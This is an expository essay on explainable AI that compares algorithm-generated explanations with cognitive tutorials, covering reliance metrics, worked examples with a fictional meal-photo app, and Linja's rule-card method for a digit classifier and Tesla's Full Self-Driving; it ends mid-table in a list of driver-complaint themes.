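# Cognitive tutorials and experiential learning as alternatives to algorithm-generated explanations

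## Explanations, tutorials and what counts as appropriate reliance

Explainable AI (XAI) research tries to make AI systems understandable to the people who work with them. This matters a great deal when a person must decide whether to accept a system's recommendation, as a doctor does with a suggested diagnosis or a loan officer with a credit score. The systems make mistakes, so users who accept every recommendation will accept the wrong ones too, but they get no benefit from the system if they reject them all.

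Most XAI methods are algorithms that generate an explanation of a system's output. The alternative is to train the user. A cognitive tutorial is a lesson that a person writes about a particular system. It uses worked cases and practice to teach what the system does well, what its limits are and how it typically fails.

Two psychologists, Gary Klein of the firm MacroCognition and Shane Mueller of Michigan Technological University, are the main proponents of such training. Both worked in the explainable AI programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), the programme concentrated on machine learning and deep neural networks because managers can understand and defend a simple statistical model but not a deep network. *Non-algorithms for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mueller,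 Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) lists the cognitive tutorial among several ideas that could supplement or replace computed explanations.

### One recommendation, explained and taught

A phone app might judge from a photograph of a meal whether fat makes up 30 per cent or more of its nutrients. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) gave volunteers questions of this kind and a simulated AI to help answer them. The app and its numbers are fictional.

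The photograph shows a salad and the app's output is "yes". Software could explain that output in several ways:

- A list of feature weights gives each ingredient that the app recognised a number for how hard it pushed the output towards yes or no: avocado +0.5, bacon +0.3, lettuce −0.2.
- A heat map colours the photograph itself. One way to make it is to cover a patch of the picture, run the app again, and repeat this for every patch. The patches whose loss changes the output most come out red. In this photograph the red sits on some pale green cubes.
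- A counterfactual names a change that would have flipped the output: without the avocado, the app would have answered "no".

Now suppose the cubes are really apple. A user who reads the ingredient list and then looks closely at the plate may catch the mistake, but a user in a hurry may see a detailed account and accept the answer.

A tutorial about the same app might not include this salad. Its author would first try the app on many meals and look for a pattern in the mistakes. The tutorial might then teach that the app is nearly always right about plain foods that lie apart on the plate. It might also teach that the app judges by colour and shape, so it mistakes apple for avocado and beetroot for bacon, and that it misses fat a camera can't see, such as the oil in a dressing. The learner would work through meals the app gets right and meals it gets wrong, guessing which each one is before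 seeing the answer. Weeks later, if the app showed only "yes" for a new salad, the learner would have a reason to check whether the green cubes were avocado or apple.

The weights, the heat map and the counterfactual are local explanations because each covers one output. A global explanation covers how the system behaves in general. It need not be a tutorial, since software can also generate global explanations, such as a ranking of the ingredients that count most across thousands of photographs. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021), in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, class experiential training with global explanation, but note that it builds general understanding from single cases.

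The learner leaves the lesson with a mental model, a working idea of how the system behaves that is good enough to predict it at least some of the time. The model may be crude ("it goes by colour") or wrong. Researchers can probe it with a knowledge test or by asking people why the system might fail. For people who write tutorials, the important part of a mental model is its boundary conditions, the circumstances in which the system's behaviour changes, for instance from usually right to usually wrong. In the fictional app, dressing on a salad is a boundary condition.

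### Two ratios for reliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a bank adviser's client. The client may distrust the adviser but still decide that following the advice is the best option available, or may trust the adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) argues that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

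Appropriate reliance most commonly means following the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. Researchers have not agreed on one way to count these, and *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) says appropriate reliance is not well defined.

Part of the difficulty is overlap. If a user already thinks the salad is fatty, and the app's correct output is "yes", the user's final answer agrees with right advice. Nobody can tell from this whether the user relied on the app at all. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people answer first, then show the advice, then let them revise. With a yes-or-no question this gives eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer, each of them right or wrong. In four of the eight the advice merely repeats the first answer, and Schemmer and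 colleagues leave those out. They sort the remaining cases into two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance looks at cases in which the person's first answer was wrong and the advice was right. It is the share of those cases in which the person switches to the advice. The rest is underreliance.
- Relative self-reliance looks at cases in which the person's first answer was right and the advice was wrong. It is the share of those cases in which the person keeps the first answer. The rest is overreliance.

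Both ratios run from 0 to 1, and someone who relied perfectly would score 1 on each. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will, because some of a system's errors are random and follow no pattern that a person could learn. If all errors were random, the best policy would be to always go with whichever is right more often, the person or the system. Judging case by case helps only when some errors are systematic. A tutorial can therefore teach people that the system mistakes apple for avocado, but not how to spot its random errors.

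Schemmer and colleagues also use "appropriate reliance" in a stricter, yes-or-no sense, in which a person achieves it only if they and the system together are right more often than either would be alone. Two studies can therefore use the term for different achievements.

The answer-first procedure has two drawbacks. It changes the task, since people who have already committed to an answer may hold on to it, or may think harder about the advice than they otherwise would. It also differs from many workplaces, where the recommendation is on the screen from the start. Schoeffer and colleagues study this situation, in which researchers can measure only how much right and wrong advice people follow. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Ten measured only whether people ended up following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, 10 used the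 approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and 2 tested whether the AI's influence had helped or harmed the decision. Raees and Papangelis see no consensus on metrics yet.

### A hundred plates

In the meal app example, suppose a user judges 100 plates. The app is right on 70 of them, and the user's first answers are right on 60. Both are right on 40 plates and both are wrong on 10. We assume the user keeps the first answer on these 50, since the app agrees with it. On the remaining 50, the user's first answer is wrong and the app is right on 30, and the reverse is true on 20.

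The table compares three situations. In the first, the user sees recommendations without explanations. In the second, the developer has added an explanation that impresses the user but doesn't help them spot errors. In the third, the user has learned, by whatever means, to tell good advice from bad somewhat more reliably.

| | Bare advice | Impressive explanation | Better judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
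| Stated trust, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Switches to right advice (of 30 plates) | 12 | 20 | 21 |
| Keeps right answer against wrong advice (of 20 plates) | 16 | 8 | 16 |
| Relative AI reliance | 40% | 67% | 70% |
| Relative self-reliance | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Final answers that match the app | 66 | 82 | 75 |
| Right final answers | 68 | 68 | 77 |

With the impressive explanation, trust rises by a full point and the user follows the app on 16 more plates. Accuracy stays at 68 because the user gains eight right answers by accepting good advice and loses eight by accepting bad advice. Most errors now come from accepting bad advice. Measuring only accuracy would miss this large change in behaviour, and the explanation would look like a success if trust were the only measure.

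In neither of these two situations does the user improve on the app, which is right on 70 plates by itself. Schemmer and colleagues give a condition for when a person does. The right answers that the person defends against wrong advice must outnumber the right advice that the person turns down:

relative self-reliance × (cases with a right first answer and wrong advice) > (1 − relative AI reliance) × (cases with a wrong first answer and right advice)

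With bare advice, the user gains 16 plates and loses 18 relative to the app's own score. With the impressive explanation, the user gains 8 and loses 10, so the result is again two plates below the app's score. With better judgement, the user gains 16 and loses 9, finishing seven plates above it.

Some evidence supports the trade-off in the second column. Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. In their statistical model, people who trusted the AI more had higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance, though both links were weak. Explanations can have the same two effects. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations with example cases led to higher relative AI reliance than feature-based ones, and to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation.

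A gain in accuracy also doesn't necessarily mean that people have become better at noticing an AI's errors. When the AI is right more often than not, they can raise their accuracy just by agreeing with it more. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine an AI that is right 70 per cent of the time and a person who follows half of its recommendations without being able to tell which ones are correct. The person is right 50 per cent of the time, and two different aids each raise that to 60 per cent. With the first aid, the person follows only 30 per cent of the recommendations, all of them correct. With the second, the person follows 90 per cent, but the recommendations they reject were all correct too. By Schoeffer and colleagues' formula, rejecting a tenth of the recommendations at random would have given a higher accuracy of 66 per cent.

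Something like this seems to happen in real data. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), natural-language explanations raised the overall appropriate-reliance score by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. However, their effect on how often people followed the advice did not detectably differ between correct and incorrect advice.

### Prediction, trust and reliance

Researchers can test whether an explanation or a lesson works in three different ways. They can ask people to predict the system's output, which tests their mental model, give them a questionnaire on trust, or observe what they do with right and wrong advice. If the results agreed, researchers could rely on prediction tests and questionnaires, which are easier to run than studies of realistic decisions.

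Buçinca and colleagues tested this with plates of food. They compared two kinds of explanation: four photographs of similar meals whose fat content the AI had on record, and a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised. The simulated AI was right on three quarters of the plates.

In a first experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content of each plate and predicted what the AI would decide. They were right 64 per cent of the time with both kinds of explanation, below the 75 per cent they would have scored by always assuming that the AI was right. They trusted the AI slightly more with the example photographs, 3.55 against 3.40 on a five-point scale.

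In a second experiment, participants made their own decisions about the fat content. Sixty-five people saw recommendations with explanations, and this time trust was higher with the ingredient list (3.68) than with the photographs (3.44). Yet when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 63 per cent of the time with the photographs and only 48 per cent with the list. The prediction test had found no difference between the explanations, but there was a sizeable one in people's decisions, and they put more trust in the version that left them worse at catching errors. The groups were small and consisted of paid online workers, but Buçinca and colleagues report that a near-identical repeat of both experiments gave the same main results.

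They suggest that the reason is mental effort. Nobody can predict an AI's output without attending to the AI, so a prediction test forces people to study the explanation. People making a decision can skip it, and they tend to avoid mental work when they can. In a small follow-up consistent with this account, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, which also forces attention, and 8 of them preferred the example photographs, as participants in the prediction test had.

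Prediction and reliance also differ for the simpler reason that a user can know what the system will output without knowing whether the output is true. A user may be certain that the app will answer "yes" to anything with pale green cubes in it, and still be unable to tell apple from avocado in the photograph. A nutritionist can reject the app's bad advice without knowing how the app works. A good mental model helps with reliance only if it covers when the system is wrong and the user remembers to consult it when deciding.

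Trust scores carry some information about behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more willingness to rely on the AI followed its recommendations more often. The correlation was 0.425, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how often people followed the AI. This measure includes both appropriate and inappropriate reliance. Behaviour can also change when trust barely does. In the hotel-review experiment, highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance from about 30 to 39 per cent, while average trust went from 4.45 to 4.40 out of 7.

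## Klein and Mueller's argument for teaching users

Klein and Mueller were working on users' mental models before the DARPA programme began. *Improving Users' Mental Models of Intelligent Software Tools* (Mueller and Klein, 2011) proposed an Experiential User Guide, which lets people try out a tool, watch it succeed and fail, and learn its boundary conditions.

By 2021 the name had become "cognitive tutorial". ShadowBox Training's *AIQ* (2021), which describes the tools of a team Klein leads, calls it an "up-front tutorial" that gives users a better mental model of their AI system. XAITK's *Psychological Models of Explanatory Reasoning*, an online collection of the DARPA team's work, includes a guide to writing one.

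The newer term, "cognitive tutorial", also covers more kinds of lesson than the 2011 proposal, which centred on experience of the tool. Linja (2023), in *Explicit Rule Learning*, a doctoral dissertation that Mueller supervised, includes written rules and cheat sheets. She argues that novices given only cases have to work out for themselves which features matter, and that a large number of cases overwhelms them. A cognitive tutorial can therefore state its lesson outright, whereas the earlier guide relied on users to infer it from what they saw.

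Klein and Mueller make stronger claims for experience in some places than in others. In *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller and colleagues list experiential training in a table as "necessary" for understanding intelligent systems, but in the text they write only that it "can be helpful". The argument below depends only on the weaker claim.

### Seven premises

Klein, Mueller and their co-authors make their case in pieces, across papers from 2011 to 2023. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

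1. Users try to work out for themselves how a system behaves, whatever explanation they receive. (Observation)
2. Users need an explanation when something surprises them or gets in the way of a goal, not at every output. (Observation)
3. Understanding of a system develops over repeated use. (Observation)
4. Reasons for single outputs do not add up to knowledge of the system's boundary conditions. (Inference)
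5. Contrasts between cases, and failures in particular, teach those boundaries. (Inference)
6. Users who understand a system in this way will rely on it more appropriately. (Inference)
7. Developers should therefore give users selected experiences of the system, including failures, and let them explore it. (Design preference)

The original papers don't sort the claims this way. In *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* (2023), Hoffman, Miller and colleagues, including Klein and Mueller, offer twelve "principles" to guide developers. They say readers might take these as cautionary tales or, more strongly, as necessary considerations. Some principles describe what people do and others recommend what to build, so they need different kinds of support.

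### Evidence from cases and interviews

The main case-study evidence comes from explanations people received of how complex systems work, which other researchers analysed while the DARPA programme's computer scientists were building their systems. Hoffman and colleagues report that general explanations often included specific examples, and that explanations of specific events often included generalisations. They also report that recipients deliberately tried to make sense of both the system and the explanations.

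This second finding led the team to reject the model behind some early XAI research, including the DARPA programme. In that model, the software generates an explanation, the user takes it in, and performance improves. Hoffman and colleagues call this "spoon feeding". Their own model is a loop in which users explain the system to themselves, act, and refine their mental model. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2026), in *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*, start from the similar idea that people facing something complex use explanations to learn.

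The collection is good evidence about how people come to understand complex systems. However, Hoffman and colleagues describe it only as "large", and it doesn't compare people who had a lesson with people who had a heat map. It therefore supports the first premise but doesn't establish how useful tutorials are.

In *The Stakeholder Playbook for Explaining AI Systems*, Hoffman, Klein and colleagues (2021) report interviews with people who often had several roles at once in relation to an AI system. Some said they would rather dive in and play with the system than be spoon-fed an explanation of how it works. This also fits the idea of learning from experience, but it is a problem for up-front tutorials, because these users may skip them too.

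Mueller and colleagues also cite Kaur and colleagues (2020), who found that people typically did not use interpretability tools as the designers intended. Mueller and colleagues take this as a sign of how much people need to explain things to themselves. The finding could equally mean that nobody had taught these users how the tools work, which would be a different argument for training.

Hoffman and colleagues base the premise about surprise on psychological research on curiosity, interviews with stakeholders and earlier XAI work. They list 14 questions that can prompt a user to want an explanation. Only three are about something the system has already done: what it just did, why it didn't do something else, and what it would have done if the case had been different. A heat map beside every output doesn't directly answer other questions on the list, such as what the system can't do, how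 to avoid its failures, and what to do when it gets something wrong.

Some experimental evidence also supports the claim that explanations matter more at some moments than others. Lamia Alam, who co-wrote *Principles of Explanation*, studied medical diagnosis for her 2020 master's thesis. She found that physicians gave different explanations at different points in the diagnostic process. In her tests with a simulated AI diagnosis system, explanations affected users' trust and satisfaction only at critical points, when the system was making errors or the diagnosis was changing. However, these results don't show that well-timed explanations led to better decisions.

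The premise also does not show that constant explanations do harm. Hoffman and colleagues say it is still unclear whether a permanent explanation display worsens people's performance by taking up screen space.

The same premise is a problem for tutorials, since an up-front lesson comes before the system has surprised anyone. A tutorial's designer can try to create that surprise by having learners predict what the system will do with a case and then showing them that it fails. That may work for failures the designer knows about, but it can't help with those nobody anticipated.

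### Learning over repeated use

Understanding takes repeated use partly because a machine learning system can change as it receives new data. Users then have to find out what has changed and whether the new data are valid. They may also want to return to an earlier case or test the system on cases of their own. Hoffman and colleagues add that people at work always feel some mixture of justified and unjustified trust and mistrust, and that this mixture is rarely stable. Reliance on an AI can collapse at once when it makes a mistake that no human would make, such as confusing a turtle with a rifle.

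Use alone may not teach people enough. Drawing on research on intelligent tutoring systems, which are programs that teach a subject, Hoffman and colleagues say that designers of an explanation system need to work from a model of instruction, which in turn rests on a model of how people learn. This supports planning what users will learn rather than just giving them the software, but it is advice to designers, not a comparison of taught and untaught users.

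The 2019 literature review by Mueller and colleagues also covers the history of systems that explain and instruct. They call it "necessarily selective" and say they wanted to bring together key ideas rather than summarise every publication. The review shows that ideas about exploration and self-explanation have a long history in research on intelligent software, but readers can't use it to count how many studies do and don't support each premise.

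The team's own account of explanation also limits the case for learning from experience. According to *Principles of Explanation*, a good explanation can quickly reorganise what a person knows and spare them slow trial and error. If so, one well-chosen sentence about the meal app's tendency to judge by colour might teach a user as much as dozens of plates would. Linja's written rules fit this view better than free exploration does.

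### From single outputs to boundaries

The fourth premise separates tutorials most clearly from local explanations. Suppose a user of the meal app sees a heat map with every output. Over a month the red patches fall on pale green cubes 30 times, and on six of those plates the cubes are really apple. The maps don't mark the mistakes, so to learn the boundary the user has to find out which plates the app got wrong, remember their heat maps, and notice what the six had in common. A tutorial writer can do this work once and then show every learner an avocado salad next to an apple salad.

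According to Linja, local explanations depend on the assumption that similar cases will come up with some regularity, so that a user who has learned them will recognise them later and know what to do. This is plausible if the app makes the same mistake every week, but much less so if the important failures are rare.

The premise is too strong if it means that single cases can never add up to general knowledge. Tutorials are full of single cases, and Mueller and colleagues themselves say that people often understand a complex system through a mixture of general and local material. They can defend the narrower claim that single cases rarely add up to general knowledge unless someone has selected or compared them. They note that examples chosen at random may not help at all.

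Alam's thesis also offers limited support. As the premise would suggest, she found that reasons for a particular decision improved users' immediate satisfaction, while general explanations affected their final judgements of how well they understood the system. But people often overestimate how well they understand complex systems, and Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that little research has compared the two kinds of explanation.

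The argument for contrasts uses the same logic as an experiment. If only one thing differs between two cases and the output changes, that thing caused the change. A learner might see two photographs of the same lettuce, one plain and one with a pale green dressing. If the app answers "yes" only to the second, the learner knows that the dressing changed the answer. If it answers "no" to both, although the dressing pushes the fat content over 30 per cent, the learner has found something the app fails to detect.

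The team built this preference into a scale, the Self-Explanation Scorecard, which ranks the kinds of information a system can offer its users. It has eight levels:

1. no explanation
2. features, including heat maps
3. examples of successes
4. general descriptions of the mechanism
5. the AI's reasoning, such as its decision rules
6. examples of failures
7. comparisons
8. diagnoses of why failures happened

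Mueller and colleagues "suppose" that higher levels are generally more useful to someone trying to understand a system, but they say the order is not a claim about which level will work best in a given case. They give an argument for ranking failures four levels above heat maps but no measurements, so the ranking is mostly a design preference.

Contrasts and examples of failure can also be unhelpful. Hoffman and colleagues warn that a contrast may be useful only to someone who already knows how the system typically behaves. Failures stand out so much that one learners don't understand may simply frustrate them and make them distrust the system. A tutorial that shows ten bad mistakes without indicating how rare they are could teach people to reject good advice.

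The claim that understanding leads to appropriate reliance has the least support, though the whole case for tutorials as a decision aid depends on it. *Principles of Explanation* states it in a single sentence, which cites no study. In Buçinca and colleagues' food experiments, results on prediction tasks did not match results on decision tasks, so a lesson could improve people's predictions without changing which advice they follow.

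### The reply for computed explanations

Someone who prefers computed explanations can accept most of the premises and still reject the conclusion, because a tutorial ends before the decisions begin. A user who studied the meal app in March has to remember in June that it confuses apple with avocado, and notice that this confusion matters for the plate at hand. A list of ingredients that includes "avocado +0.5" is on the screen at that moment, so the user can see which item to check.

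A computed explanation also addresses the case at hand, so it can reveal a failure that nobody knew about. A heat map might, for instance, turn red over the tablecloth instead of the food. The tutorial covers only the failures its author found. No tutorial can teach random errors, so an explanation of the particular output may be the only help available for those.

A tutorial also needs an author who has studied the system, whereas explanation software, once built, can explain each new output with almost no extra work. Linja answers that the author need not be an expert, because a newcomer can develop the content within six weeks of using the system. That is little work for a diagnostic tool that a hospital will keep for years, but a lot for an app that changes every month.

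Klein and Mueller themselves point out that systems change, which makes this problem worse. If the developers retrain the meal app and it stops confusing apple with avocado, anyone who took the old tutorial will doubt correct answers about green cubes. Somebody has to notice this and write a new lesson, whereas the new version of the app generates its heat map automatically.

The team's best answer to all this is that people do not necessarily engage with explanation tools, which Hoffman and colleagues make one of their principles. They cite an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina (2022) on judgements about nutrition. Participants who saw the AI's explanation without its recommendation made better decisions and learned more than those who saw only the recommendation or both. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that withholding the recommendation makes people think harder.

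This answer is a weaker argument for tutorials than it might seem. It shows that an explanation on the screen is not enough by itself. But the people who learned most had no tutorial, so explanations given during the task can teach if the task makes people use them. Tutorials have a similar problem, because learners can click through them without thinking.

Software may also be able to explain boundaries. Hoffman and colleagues themselves defend counterfactuals as a way to show users how to explore cases at the edge of the system's competence. In *Understanding on the Edge* (2026), a language model wrote explanations of software boundary cases, where a small change in the input changes how a program behaves. Participants wanted more pairs of examples close to the boundary, and they saw uses for the explanations in learning and documentation. These are opinions about software testing, and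 the study did not measure whether anyone relied on an AI more appropriately. Still, if software can find such pairs and explain them well, teaching boundaries no longer requires a human author.

### Replacing or adding to computed explanations

Klein and Mueller leave developers free to use computed explanations. In *Non-algorithms for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mueller and colleagues say that methods such as the cognitive tutorial can "augment or replace" them, and that some may provide a complete explanation on their own. The same article covers a Discovery platform and a system for sharing explanations among users. In *Collaborative Explainable AI*, Mamun, Hoffman and Mueller (2021) describe the sharing system as a question-and-answer site where users post what they have worked out about an AI, since others would otherwise never hear of it. They write that this approach, too,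 "may augment" algorithms.

*Principles of Explanation* goes further towards combining algorithm-generated explanations with teaching. Mueller and colleagues write that an explanation taken straight from an algorithm is rarely useful at first, and that it needs instructions, tutorial activities, comparisons or a way to explore. They accept that a good system may start with an algorithm's explanation, and suggest that several related heat maps shown as examples may teach more than either heat maps or examples alone. Later work repeats the criticism of algorithmic explanations without insisting on tutorials. Mamun, Novak and Salwei, in *Beyond Algorithms* (2026), argue that traditional XAI may help developers but often fails clinicians, patients and caregivers, who need explanations that fit their tasks and decisions. A computed explanation could also meet that need.

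The two claims need different experiments. To show that a tutorial can replace computed explanations, researchers would have to find that people who took the tutorial and then saw only recommendations relied on the system at least as appropriately as untrained people who saw explanations. To show that a tutorial adds something to computed explanations, they would need to give everyone the explanations, train only half, and find that the trained half did better. Klein and Mueller's papers make the second result more likely, because their observations suggest that people learn from several sources at once.

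## How a cognitive tutorial is built

Linja explains how to write a cognitive tutorial, and she wrote two herself. One teaches people how a simple program reads handwritten digits. The other covers Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and turns by itself but needs a driver to watch the road and take over when it goes wrong. Her method follows an authoring guide that Mueller's team wrote for the DARPA programme in 2021.

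She divides the work differently in different chapters, but it comes to seven steps:

1. Collect the system's failures and anything else that surprises its users.
2. Group them into problems.
3. Choose the problems that matter most, by frequency and severity.
4. State each one as a rule, including where the rule stops applying.
5. Pick successes and failures to illustrate the rule.
6. Write practice questions with feedback.
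7. Test learners on new cases.

### From complaints to rules

The author first finds out who will use the system and what they want from it, then gathers the system's errors, gaps, odd tendencies and the workarounds people have found. Linja suggests many sources, including interviews with expert users and developers, bug databases, online forums, videos and the author's own attempts to use the system. She advises authors not to rank problems or draft rules yet. An author who settles on a rule early may stop noticing cases that don't fit it. The author should also keep the individual stories, because they can serve as examples later.

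Grouping reduces the incidents to a short list of problems. Forty complaints about the fictional meal app might come down to three: apple mistaken for avocado, beetroot mistaken for bacon, and oil the camera can't detect. Groups are more helpful when they are based on something users can notice in advance. Users can recognise a salad with pale green cubes, but they couldn't work out which lunches to check from a group called "wrong answers about lunch".

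Linja gives priority to problems that happen often and those with serious consequences. These criteria can conflict. If a car brakes jerkily every few minutes, which is annoying, and occasionally drifts towards oncoming traffic, which can kill someone, the author has to decide which problem to spend the learner's time on. A third criterion is how much a problem reveals about the system in general. "It judges by colour and shape" explains both the apple and the beetroot, so it may be more useful than a separate rule for each.

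The choice also depends on the learners. Linja would teach novices the basic tendencies of a system and teach experienced users the rare cases, such as how FSD handles roadworks where both directions share one lane. She would also drop the practice questions for experts. This part of the method is only a proposal, because everyone in her experiments was a novice.

A finished rule gives the most likely output, the context in which it applies, the features that matter, what change to the input would alter the output and, if possible, the likely reason for the output. The rule should be short enough for learners to repeat to themselves. It doesn't have to be true every time, but it should include an estimate of how often it holds.

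Rules should also not overlap. Suppose one rule is that the meal app answers "yes" to pale green cubes, and another is that it answers "no" when the fat is in the dressing. A learner who knows both rules still can't predict the answer for a salad of lettuce, apple cubes and oil, because both apply. After her early experiments, Linja removed cases like this from her practice and test questions. That makes a lesson easier to learn, but users will still meet such cases at work.

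The examples on a rule card show cases where the rule applies and cases where it may not. There must be enough examples to show a pattern, but not too many. In the practice questions that follow, the learner sees a new input and predicts the output. The feedback then shows whether the prediction was right, which rule applied and why.

Linja argues that feedback is easier to write when a lesson states rules than when it only gives examples. A learner who works out their own theory from 40 examples may have gone wrong anywhere, and the lesson's author can't see where. If the lesson states the rule, the author can write feedback that points to the part the learner missed.

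The test, though not strictly part of the lesson, can reveal problems with the lesson as well as with the learner. If many questions fit none of the rules, and the questions represent the situations users will meet, the author has left something out. Test cases should not repeat cases from the lesson, or learners may just remember the answers. Linja found some repeats among her digits and replaced them.

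### Ten formats

A cognitive tutorial can use formats other than rule cards. Linja names ten formats, and the table gives an invented example of each for the meal app.

| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| Walkthrough | The lesson follows one salad from the photograph to the list of ingredients to the answer "yes", and points out where apple became avocado. |
| Forced-choice scenario | The learner sees two plates and picks the one that the app will get wrong. |
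| Induced errors | The learner photographs apple cubes under different lamps until the app mistakes them for avocado. |
| New problem with an expert's solution | The learner decides how to check the app's answer about a stew, then reads how an experienced user did it. |
| Rule training and untraining | The learner starts out believing that the app can spot greasy food, and unlearns this after seeing it miss the oil in three dressings. |
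| Contrasting cases | Two photographs show the same salad with and without green cubes. The app answers "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. |
| Sequence of changes | The author takes away the bacon and the answer stays "yes", then takes away the avocado and it becomes "no". |
| Mental model matrix | The learner fills in a grid on how the app works and fails, and on how people use and misunderstand it. |
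| Cheat sheet | A note on the fridge says to check green cubes and ask about the dressing. |
| ShadowBox | The learner decides what to do with the app's answer and compares the decision with those of experts. |

The mental model matrix is a grid with four boxes. Two cover how the system works ("it goes by colour and shape") and how it fails ("it can't see oil"). The other two cover how users get good results from it ("spread the food out before taking the photograph") and how they get confused ("they think 'no' means low in calories"). The last box is easy to forget because the confusion it covers isn't a fault in the software. An app can be right about fat and still mislead someone who wanted to know about calories.

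ShadowBox is a training method that Klein developed to help novices see a situation as experts do. The learner reads a story that stops at several decision points. At each point, the learner ranks the options and writes down the reasons, then reads how a panel of experts ranked them and why. In the meal app example, a dietitian might get the answer "no" for a restaurant salad and rank three options: accept the answer, ask the kitchen about the dressing, or take another photograph.

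In this exercise the learner practises deciding whether to follow the advice. Most of the other formats only train people to predict what the system will do. ShadowBox also needs a panel of experts who know the system, and for a new product there may not be any.

Linja calls her own format Explicit Rule Learning. The learner first studies a rule card, which is a single page about one rule, and then answers practice questions with feedback.

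### A rule card for zeros and sixes

Linja's digit lesson began on the Discovery Platform, a tool that lets people explore an AI system by looking through its outputs. The version Linja used contains a linear support vector machine, a fairly simple classifier that separates classes with straight boundaries. The classifier learned from 10,000 handwritten digits and correctly classified 89.2 per cent of new ones.

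To find the classifier's weak points, Linja used a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the classifier reads each digit as each of the others. She chose zeros misread as 6, ones misread as 5, threes misread as 2 and fours misread as 9. She then compared correct and incorrect cases side by side, looking for visible differences. For instance, the fours misread as 9 often had a closed top. She found two to five such patterns for each pair of digits.

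A pattern that stands out in a few pictures may be a coincidence, so she found 100 fours with closed tops and 100 with open tops, and counted how many of each the classifier labeled as 4 and as 9. She did the same for about twenty patterns, or around 4,000 classifications in total. She turned the two most frequent patterns for each pair into rules, so the finished lesson had eight rules.

One of the eight is about zeros. Its rule card has four parts:

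- **Explanation.** If someone draws a zero without closing the circle, the classifier often reads it as a 6. The likely reason is that an open circle looks more like the sixes the classifier learned from than like the zeros.
- **Examples.** Pictures show zeros to which the rule applies and zeros to which it may not.
- **Probability.** Of 100 zeros with an open loop, the classifier read 78 as 6. Of 100 closed zeros, it read 60 as 0.
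- **Summary.** A sentence or two says how well the rule works.

The boundary here is the gap in the circle. Closing the gap makes a correct classification more likely, but far from certain. The card also has to account for the 22 open zeros that the classifier did not label as 6.

Now suppose a user follows the rule exactly, predicting "6" for every open zero and "0" for every closed one. If the two kinds are equally common, the user can expect this result:

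| | Open zeros | Closed zeros | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Correct predictions | 78 | 60 | 138 |
| Share correct | 78% | 60% | 69% |

The user is right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for tossing a coin, but a coin toss is a weak baseline. If the classifier read all the remaining closed zeros as 6, it answered "6" for 118 of the 200 digits (78 open and 40 closed). Someone who always predicted "6" would then be right 59 per cent of the time, the best score possible without looking at the loop. The rule improves on that by ten percentage points.

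The 69 per cent also depends on the mix. If *p* is the share of open zeros, the expected accuracy is:

0.78 × *p* + 0.60 × (1 − *p*)

If only one zero in ten is open, this is about 62 per cent. It cannot exceed 78 per cent with any mix, so a learner who remembers the rule perfectly will still make many wrong predictions. More rules can help, and Linja teaches two for each pair of digits.

### What the card leaves out

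The classifier is right 89.2 per cent of the time, yet according to the card it apparently misread more than half of these 200 zeros. Zeros could be unusually hard for it, but the sample probably contains more errors than a normal batch of zeros would. Linja did pick digits by hand for her experiments so that the classifier was right on half of them, and she told participants to assume this rate.

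Showing more mistakes than usual makes sense in a lesson, because in an ordinary batch of digits the learner would have to go through about nine correct answers to see one mistake. But someone who remembers the card's figures may think that the classifier misreads 40 per cent of closed zeros, so the card should also give the failure rate in normal use.

A second problem is that the card gives the rate at which the classifier reads open zeros as sixes, while a clerk who uses the classifier sees the output "6" and has to decide whether to accept it. Suppose a batch of forms contains 100 real sixes, all of which the classifier reads correctly, and 10 open zeros. At the card's rate of 78 per cent, it will read about 8 of those zeros as 6. The clerk then sees about 108 sixes, of which only about 7 per cent are errors.

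The rule is still useful to this clerk, who can check only the sixes with a suspicious loop. But the card doesn't show how many sixes to doubt. To help the clerk decide when to rely on the system, as well as predict its output, the card would need a second number showing how often the system is wrong when it gives this output for a similar-looking input.

### A rule card for a Tesla

Linja drew her material from drivers' social media posts about FSD, because she had no Tesla to drive and could not look through the system's outputs on a platform. She and her colleagues had collected the posts for a study published in 2022, which covered the first six weeks of the wider test release that began in October 2021. They split the posts into 273 statements, each about a single event, and sorted them by theme.

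Two people sorted the statements into themes independently. Their agreement was very high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The table shows some of the themes and counts only statements that both people put under the same theme.

| Theme | Example | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Use of lanes | Going straight on from a turning lane | 71 |
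| Unexpected stopping or slowing | Braking for no visible reason | 43 |
| Jerky ride | Sudden starts and stops | 22 |
| Timidness | Hesitating to commit to a turn | 20 |
| Getting in the way of other vehicles | Following too closely | 17 |
| Improper turning | Turning too wide or too tight | 12 |
| U-turns | Making a left turn instead | 2 |

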